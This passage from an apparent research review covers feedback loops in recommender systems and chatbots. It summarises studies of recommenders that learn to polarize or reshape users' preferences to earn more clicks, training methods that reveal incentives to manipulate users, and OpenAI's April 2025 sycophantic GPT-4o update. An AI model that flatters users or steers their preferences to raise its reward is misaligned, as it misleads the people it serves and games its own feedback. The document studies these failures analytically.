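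Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranking had increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what users wanted on most subjects, but it was misleading on politics.

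Asking people what they want does not solve every problem either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side, but hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the amount of content from the user's own side did not increase. These simulations could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, far fewer than a platform can.

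### Experiments on users' attitudes

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranking to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

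Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* summarises two related experiments that also found little effect, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that reduced reshares. The second is particularly relevant to Facebook's internal findings. Reshares may have carried more toxic material, but reducing them did not measurably change users' opinions during the experiment. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the experiments showed the limits of depolarizing people by changing their feeds.

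A later experiment on X suggests one reason why turning off a ranking may have little effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the about 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

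Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led new users of the feed to follow conservative political activists, while people who turned it off kept following the same accounts as before. The participants in the 2020 Meta experiment had also started with algorithmic feeds, so their earlier exposure may have had effects that a chronological feed did not undo.

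This does not prove that the 2020 study missed an effect. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The conservative shift also depended on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues say the owner's preferences can affect what it promotes. The experiment found no change in partisanship or in affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the opposing one.

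Other researchers have reduced that difference by changing the ranking rule. In a ten-day experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts lower in X's feed, which reduced the difference by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that gave them either the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added news from reliable sources.

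Averaged across the five alternatives, the difference fell by 1.5 points, which would reverse about two and a half years of growth at the US rate of about 0.6 points a year. The wider index the researchers had chosen in advance fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and the alternatives had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

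The new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Despite years of training on engagement, X's ranking had apparently not maximized time on the site, a measure that matters to the business. However, the comparison covers only desktop use, and X's formula rewards a mixture of actions rather than time alone.

Research on YouTube also points to a large role for users' own choices. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of studies, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, so much of this viewing may reflect existing demand rather than recommendations leading viewers step by step toward extreme videos, as critics had feared. N. Liu and colleagues tested the influence of recommendations directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems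 has limited polarization effects* (2025) and found only limited effects. However, Stray and colleagues caution that experiments on simulated platforms may not carry over to normal use. Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of independent choice, since earlier recommendations may have prompted them, as happened with the accounts people followed on X.

### What short experiments on individuals cannot detect

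Most of these experiments compared people on the same platform at the same time, which hides any effect that reaches both groups. For example, a politician may write angry posts because the ranking shows them to more people. If researchers give 10,000 of a platform's 100 million users a calmer ranking, the politician still writes for everyone else, and both groups see posts selected from the same angry material. The experiment can measure how selecting different posts affects users, but not how the ranking affects what people write.

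Users also influence one another. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that changing a feed alters how people interact. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopts them for everyone, because less polarized users share less polarizing content and creators would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. To detect such effects, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities or countries and compare them.

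Some attitudes may also change too slowly for an experiment lasting weeks to detect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this as one reason that opinions on current issues shifted but party identity did not. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for users to adjust to a new feed, since industry experience suggests this takes about three months. Party loyalties formed over decades could take longer to change.

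The field experiments also changed the ranking rule or turned it off, without separately testing how often the model was retrained. They can show what happens when a feed favours different posts, but not whether updating the model every few minutes is more harmful than updating it every few months. ByteDance compared training schedules, but only by how well the resulting models predicted clicks.

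## When a learner can gain by changing the people it learns from

A program that learns from recorded clicks can improve its score only by predicting those clicks more accurately. If it trains on clicks from live use, which its own outputs influence, it can also score better when people become easier to predict or please. A news feed could improve its score by finding articles that readers already like, by increasing their taste for articles it has plenty of, or by driving away readers it serves badly.

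How developers train a live system determines whether it learns to change its users. Some methods only adapt the system to changes in users, while others reward it for causing those changes.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

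Here θ is the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters that do best on those data, and deploys the new model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on data collected while it is deployed gives the same model.

Suppose θ is the amount of sensational material in a feed, and users' mean taste for it is 1 + 0.25θ. The reward is θ × taste − θ²/2, where the last term represents fatigue. At each retraining, the developer treats the latest measured taste as fixed, so the best θ equals that taste. If the feed starts with no sensational material, taste is 1 and the first retraining gives θ = 1. This raises taste to 1.25, so the next retraining gives θ = 1.25, and the one after that gives 1.31. Both θ and taste eventually settle at 1.33.

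A learner that accounts for its own influence instead maximizes θ(1 + 0.25θ) − θ²/2, or θ − 0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 2. Taste is then 1.5 and the reward is 1, compared with 0.89 at the stable point. People with a taste of 1.5 would be best served by θ = 1.5, so this feed is too sensational even for the taste it has created. The excess increases the reward because it keeps taste high. If the developer switched to plain retraining, θ would fall to 1.5, then 1.38, and eventually back to 1.33.

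Plain retraining also changed these users' taste, from 1 to 1.33. But only the learner that accounts for its influence compares the rewards of different tastes, so it steers the population toward the tastes that yield the highest reward.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The symbols describe the data and the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes (here, the negative of the reward):

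- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in θ.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A larger γ means that the data determine the best θ more firmly.
- β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss changes when either θ or the data change.

In the feed example, ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1, so the condition holds and each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point by three-quarters. If ε were 1.25, θ would go from 1 to 2.25 to 3.81 and keep growing. Retraining can also alternate forever. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, the model will keep switching between predicting 0 and predicting 1. A traffic app could behave like this if its warnings emptied the roads it expected to be busy.

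The paper also shows that stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. A learner with weak influence will therefore behave much the same whether or not it accounts for that influence.

If influence is stronger, with ε in the feed example rising from 0.25 to 0.6, plain retraining still converges, now at θ = 2.5, but the reward that includes influence becomes θ + 0.1θ², which has no maximum. A learner maximizing that reward would increase θ to whatever limit its designers had set. This is a small example of edge instantiation, and it comes from the users' response, since the same reward has a maximum when taste is held fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the curvature can reverse in this way even when ε is below γ/β.

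Rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. In a version of the paper's coin-tossing example, a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the forecast shifts the coin's true probability to 0.7 + 0.25θ. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 77%, which is correct, but a forecast of 90% has a lower average squared error. The 90% forecast is ten points too high, since the coin then lands heads 80% of the time, but its error is lower because the coin has become more predictable.

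The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but real users remember what they saw before. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of later work, describes extensions to effects that build up over time, to several models retraining at once, and to users who lose trust after bad predictions. Retraining still converges in these cases under suitable conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for language models. The original convergence guarantee requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum. Large neural networks generally lack one, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to chatbots.

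### Incentives that a training method hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied which training methods lead a learner to exploit its influence over its own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself caused. It can be harmless or even the system's purpose, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake, preventing the crash it predicted.

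In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. For example, a feed may have an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but the incentive stays hidden if training never connects the feed's choices with which readers come back.

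Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for hidden incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point, so constant defection earns −½ per round, while constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve future conditions, just as a recommender might show unpopular posts now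 to make its users easier to please later.

Ordinary gradient descent passed both tests. It updates the weights using the current round's error or reward, without accounting for the effect on the next round.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating is in better conditions at the time of comparison, so the method tends to copy it, even though no learner's own updates counted future rewards. The method failed more often with larger populations and with shorter intervals between comparisons.

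The method failed even when it compared learners after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also failed because cooperation is correlated with good conditions, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, can fail in the same way without selection among learners. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, but this happened only from a starting point they had chosen for the purpose.

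The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its conditions, the next learner in that copy benefits. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population.

Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of readers and ten types of articles. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers became more likely to return when the top article matched their interests. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of reader types faster. One type of reader usually came to dominate.

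Ordinary training also shifted the audience, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. At the same accuracy, selection shifted the audience more than ordinary training did, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping probably failed because the copies of the audience diverged, so moving a recommender to another copy gave it readers who needed different articles.

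### A/B tests as a possible outer loop

Krueger and colleagues call offline training a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide these incentives, because developers may not realise what could reveal them. Ordinary A/B testing of product versions might do so. Suppose a company trains four versions of a chatbot on immediate ratings only. It gives each to a random group of users for a month, keeps the version whose users return most often in the last week, and builds the next four from it. If one version has made its users dependent on it, they return more often and that version wins, so the test rewards a change in users that the training never counted.

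This is an inference from how the process is structured, because Krueger and colleagues tested selection only in simulations. Choosing among four versions once a month is also much weaker selection than in some of their experiments, which used up to 1,000 learners and compared them as often as every round.

The length of the test matters because changes in users take time to affect the results. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from companies' experiments, cites the music service Pandora's test of how many advertisements to play. The effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. A two-month test would therefore give little weight to slow changes in users. A longer test would capture more of them, so it would favour a version that built dependence but also penalize one that gradually drove people away.

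In these lessons, practitioners mostly found it hard to predict a long-run outcome better than a short-run measurement of the same outcome did. However, they generally judged a predictor by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is a lower standard than predicting the size of an effect. If companies rely on short tests for this reason, their selection process probably gives only a weak reward for influence that takes effect slowly.

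A company could try a form of context swapping by moving users between versions at random during the test, so that each version received people whom the others had influenced. This might not work, given the failure in the news simulation, and the company would no longer be able to measure how each version affects people over time.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

A learner with a long horizon needs no outer loop to reveal the incentive, because its objective already includes later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the resulting behaviour user tampering. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

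In user tampering, a system increases its reward by changing the user, whereas in reward tampering it alters its own scoring rule. A recommender that polarizes a reader still earns one point per click, but it earns more points because the reader now clicks more. Several proposed safeguards against reward tampering require that the user's hidden preferences not affect what the system later observes. A recommender can't meet that requirement because it learns from clicks, which depend on those preferences.

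Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning on five simulated users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

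The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but polarized the users, and in the second half it showed left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize the centrist user, and mostly showed that user centrist articles. It also used the strategy on simulated users who had not been part of training.

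Showing the strong left user right-wing articles first could increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise this user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to the maximum of 75%. Thirty left-wing articles at the initial 40% would get 12 clicks on average, while eight right-wing articles at 10% followed by 22 left-wing ones at 75% would get 17.3.

In the simulation, however, a simpler strategy did about as well as the learned one. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the most clicks. The incentive to polarize users deliberately may therefore have been small, yet training runs consistently arrived at the polarizing strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into their simulated users, and experiments on real feeds have mostly found much smaller effects on attitudes.

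In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drifted toward what they expected the system to offer. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward them. The team compared a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one trained to maximize engagement over the whole session. They scored each recommender by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

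| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An ordinary engagement dashboard shows only the first column of scores, where the long-horizon recommender looks best. It is the worst of the four on the other two scores. The penalized versions were trained on all three scores with equal weight. This reduced the long-horizon recommender's current engagement by about 30% and greatly improved its other scores.

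A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from logged choices. A long-horizon recommender trained with that model and the penalty had a combined score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached with access to users' true behaviour. The estimates were less reliable for judging the unpenalized recommender. Its estimated combined score was 8.91, compared with a true score of 6.33, but was still lower than the penalized recommender's. The researchers had chosen a setting that would reward manipulation, and they caution that real preferences may change in more complex ways.

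### Which preferences should judge the result

In the sensational feed example, the choice of standard reverses the ranking. Feeds with θ at 1, 1.33 and 2 score 0.75, 0.89 and 1 when judged by the taste that each produces, but 0.5, 0.44 and 0 when judged by the original taste of 1.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the conspiracy material at −100 before the system influences him and at +100 afterwards. If the system counts his rating at each moment, influencing him produces a net gain from the third step. Bob then approves of the result, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

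Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developers measured his preferences, the system would have an incentive to keep him believing in them. Initial preferences can even justify changing someone. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, despite his unhappiness.

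A myopic objective removes some incentives of this kind, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes longer than its horizon to carry out or pay off. But other incentives remain. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click and damages the reader's trust later, so a myopic recommender favours it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to eliminate harmful influence.

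Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. One scores the whole interaction by the person's final preferences, which they consider close to standard training on human ratings of language-model replies. This objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because a user won over by the end can approve of everything before it. At the other extreme, one objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

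Each of the eight either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count. That is a reasonable hope for an assistant that people can correct, but it doesn't help a developer choose which number to put into an automatic training loop.

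### Tests on real people

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants used three music recommenders that differed in accuracy. Before each song, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like it, and was equally likely to predict a like or a dislike. These predictions shifted people's ratings, even for songs they already liked or disliked, and the effect was stronger when they trusted the recommender. A recommendation can therefore change the feedback a developer would use to evaluate it, though a rating given right after a song may not reflect a lasting change in taste.

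People also change their behaviour to influence the recommender. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers told some participants that a music recommender learned from their likes, and others that it learned from how long they listened. In a survey afterwards, almost half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to influence their recommendations. A click may therefore partly reflect what someone wants to be shown in future, so changes in clicks are an unreliable measure of changes in taste.

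The most direct evidence from a live feedback loop comes from a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). To reduce late-night use, the platform ran a campaign between 1 and 5 a.m. that promoted videos of celebrities encouraging people to go to sleep. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

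Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an existing interest in celebrity videos. The recommender had rarely shown such videos to some users, so it had little data on whether they would watch them. When these users responded to the sleep reminders, the recommender learned to recommend more celebrity videos. The researchers found changes in later recommendations that fit this explanation and argue that novelty or persuasion alone would not account for the pattern.

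On this account, the recommender found a taste users already had instead of creating one, though total minutes watched would be the same either way. The experiment also doesn't show a recommender giving up immediate engagement to change its users. Detecting that under Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition would require knowing what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can construct that comparison in a simulation but could only estimate it on a live platform.

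## The ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and used an A/B test with users to help decide whether to release it. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and journalists later interviewed the company's staff.

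### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It later said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a milder example. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

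OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This could reduce the flattery quickly because it required no retraining, but it left the model's weights unchanged. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

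According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version dated from late March, and staff called it GG. OpenAI described it as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the journalists report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

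### What changed in training

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal measures.

Changes that look harmless separately could have this effect when combined. Suppose the original reward scores praise for a bad business plan 0.2 below criticism, and each of three changes raises the score for praise by 0.08 relative to criticism. Any one change leaves criticism ahead by 0.12, but all three together put praise ahead by 0.04, so testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal.

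OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that the ratings likely amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports an ablation (retraining the model without one of the changes and comparing the results), so the share of the problem due to thumbs data is unknown.

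Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback, but neither account includes measurements. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, because the later post describes them as an additional signal in this update, while the earlier post presents them as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models.

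### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations included mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the new model generally did well on them. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

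The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that excessively praised an ordinary person's bad idea could pass both kinds of test.

OpenAI A/B tested the model on a small number of users and says they seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's posts give no figures for return visits.

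OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped train the model. A model trained to earn approval should get good ratings whether its answers are better or just more flattering. The tests also measure usage patterns and users' choices between two replies, but these would have the same bias if people preferred flattering replies and came back more often because of them.

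According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries' sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

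According to both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results than to the testers' objections. The company later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test could show that users liked the model, but it did not measure whether the model behaved well, which the testers were judging.

### Why approval favours agreement

Researchers had already found signs of this bias in human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic used to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance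 that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while choosing the highest-scoring of several replies reduced some forms.

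Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for when training will increase agreement with a false claim. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the claim, *r* the reward for a reply, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies, and m₀ its average over correcting ones. If training finds the best policy for this objective, the share of agreeing replies changes by

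p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The size of the increase also depends on *p*. In the earlier example of a weak business plan, a small reward gap raised the share of replies that praised the plan from 10% to 23%. If that share had started at 0.1%, the same gap and penalty would have raised it to only 0.27%, because there would have been so few agreeing replies to reinforce.

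When training pressure is weak, agreement rises or falls depending on whether agreeing replies or corrections have the higher average reward. Strong pressure gives more influence to rare replies with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0.9 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 1.5. Corrections have the higher average, and under weak pressure (β = 1), training reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under strong pressure (β = 0.1), training raises it from 20% to 66%. A developer who tried only β = 1 would conclude that this reward discouraged sycophancy.

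Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. They consider every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement. If the reward model fits the ratings exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward when this average is positive. Agreement can therefore win most of the votes and still get the lower average reward. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so correction gets the higher average reward.

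The team tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger number of replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The test did not include OpenAI's reward signals.

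Shapira and colleagues also conjecture why a thumbs-up may be worse than a paid rating, though they did not test the idea. If people prefer answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. In ChatGPT, the person who presses the button has usually written the prompt. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment compared replies to someone else's prompt, but they still sometimes chose the sycophantic reply, particularly for the harder misconceptions.

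The bias looks smaller and less uniform across a wider set of ratings. Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In the Anthropic collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies from competing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection rated by people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, where agreeing was appropriate.

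On invalid claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The difference may arise because people are more lenient toward answers to their own questions, but the two groups also saw different examples and received different instructions. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena probably most resembles ChatGPT's feedback buttons, so the small average bias in the other two is limited reassurance.

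Experiments show that sycophancy can raise more than immediate ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

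Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the AI and were 13% more inclined to return to it, even though sycophancy made them less willing to repair their conflicts. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions to return, so their result doesn't establish that people would come back more often. The employees' account of HH's daily return rate suggests that they would, but it came without published numbers.

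The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the results don't show whether participants were rewarding support or punishing disapproval. This matters less for training, because either reaction gives the agreeable reply a higher score.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour or personality to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* also describes a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

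The value of that last change depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries' sources are right, HH already did well on daily return visits, so OpenAI might have made the same mistake if it had replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits. Asking people weeks later whether ChatGPT's advice had helped could give a different result, although someone who acted on bad advice may not realise it was bad.

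Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If flattery attracts users, as Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest, such a target makes it harder to keep a less flattering model, though it doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more flattering again.

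### How sycophantic newer models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and the older GPT-4o. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and labelled the claim in each beforehand. A language model judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 99 held-out examples, its verdicts matched those of human experts 92.9% of the time.

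The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so severe sycophancy is avoidable in current chatbots. The rate averaged 34.2% when the message suggested the user was unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to sycophancy, though they don't show that it did so in April 2025. The users were fictional and the messages deliberately difficult, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often the models flatter people in normal use.

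Cheng and colleagues used a different test on 11 models, mostly from an earlier generation. They took 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and the community said yes. On average, the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

Percentages from the two tests can't be compared directly, because the tests count different things as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that none of the reviewed studies measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic replies. It recommends calling the results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured this.

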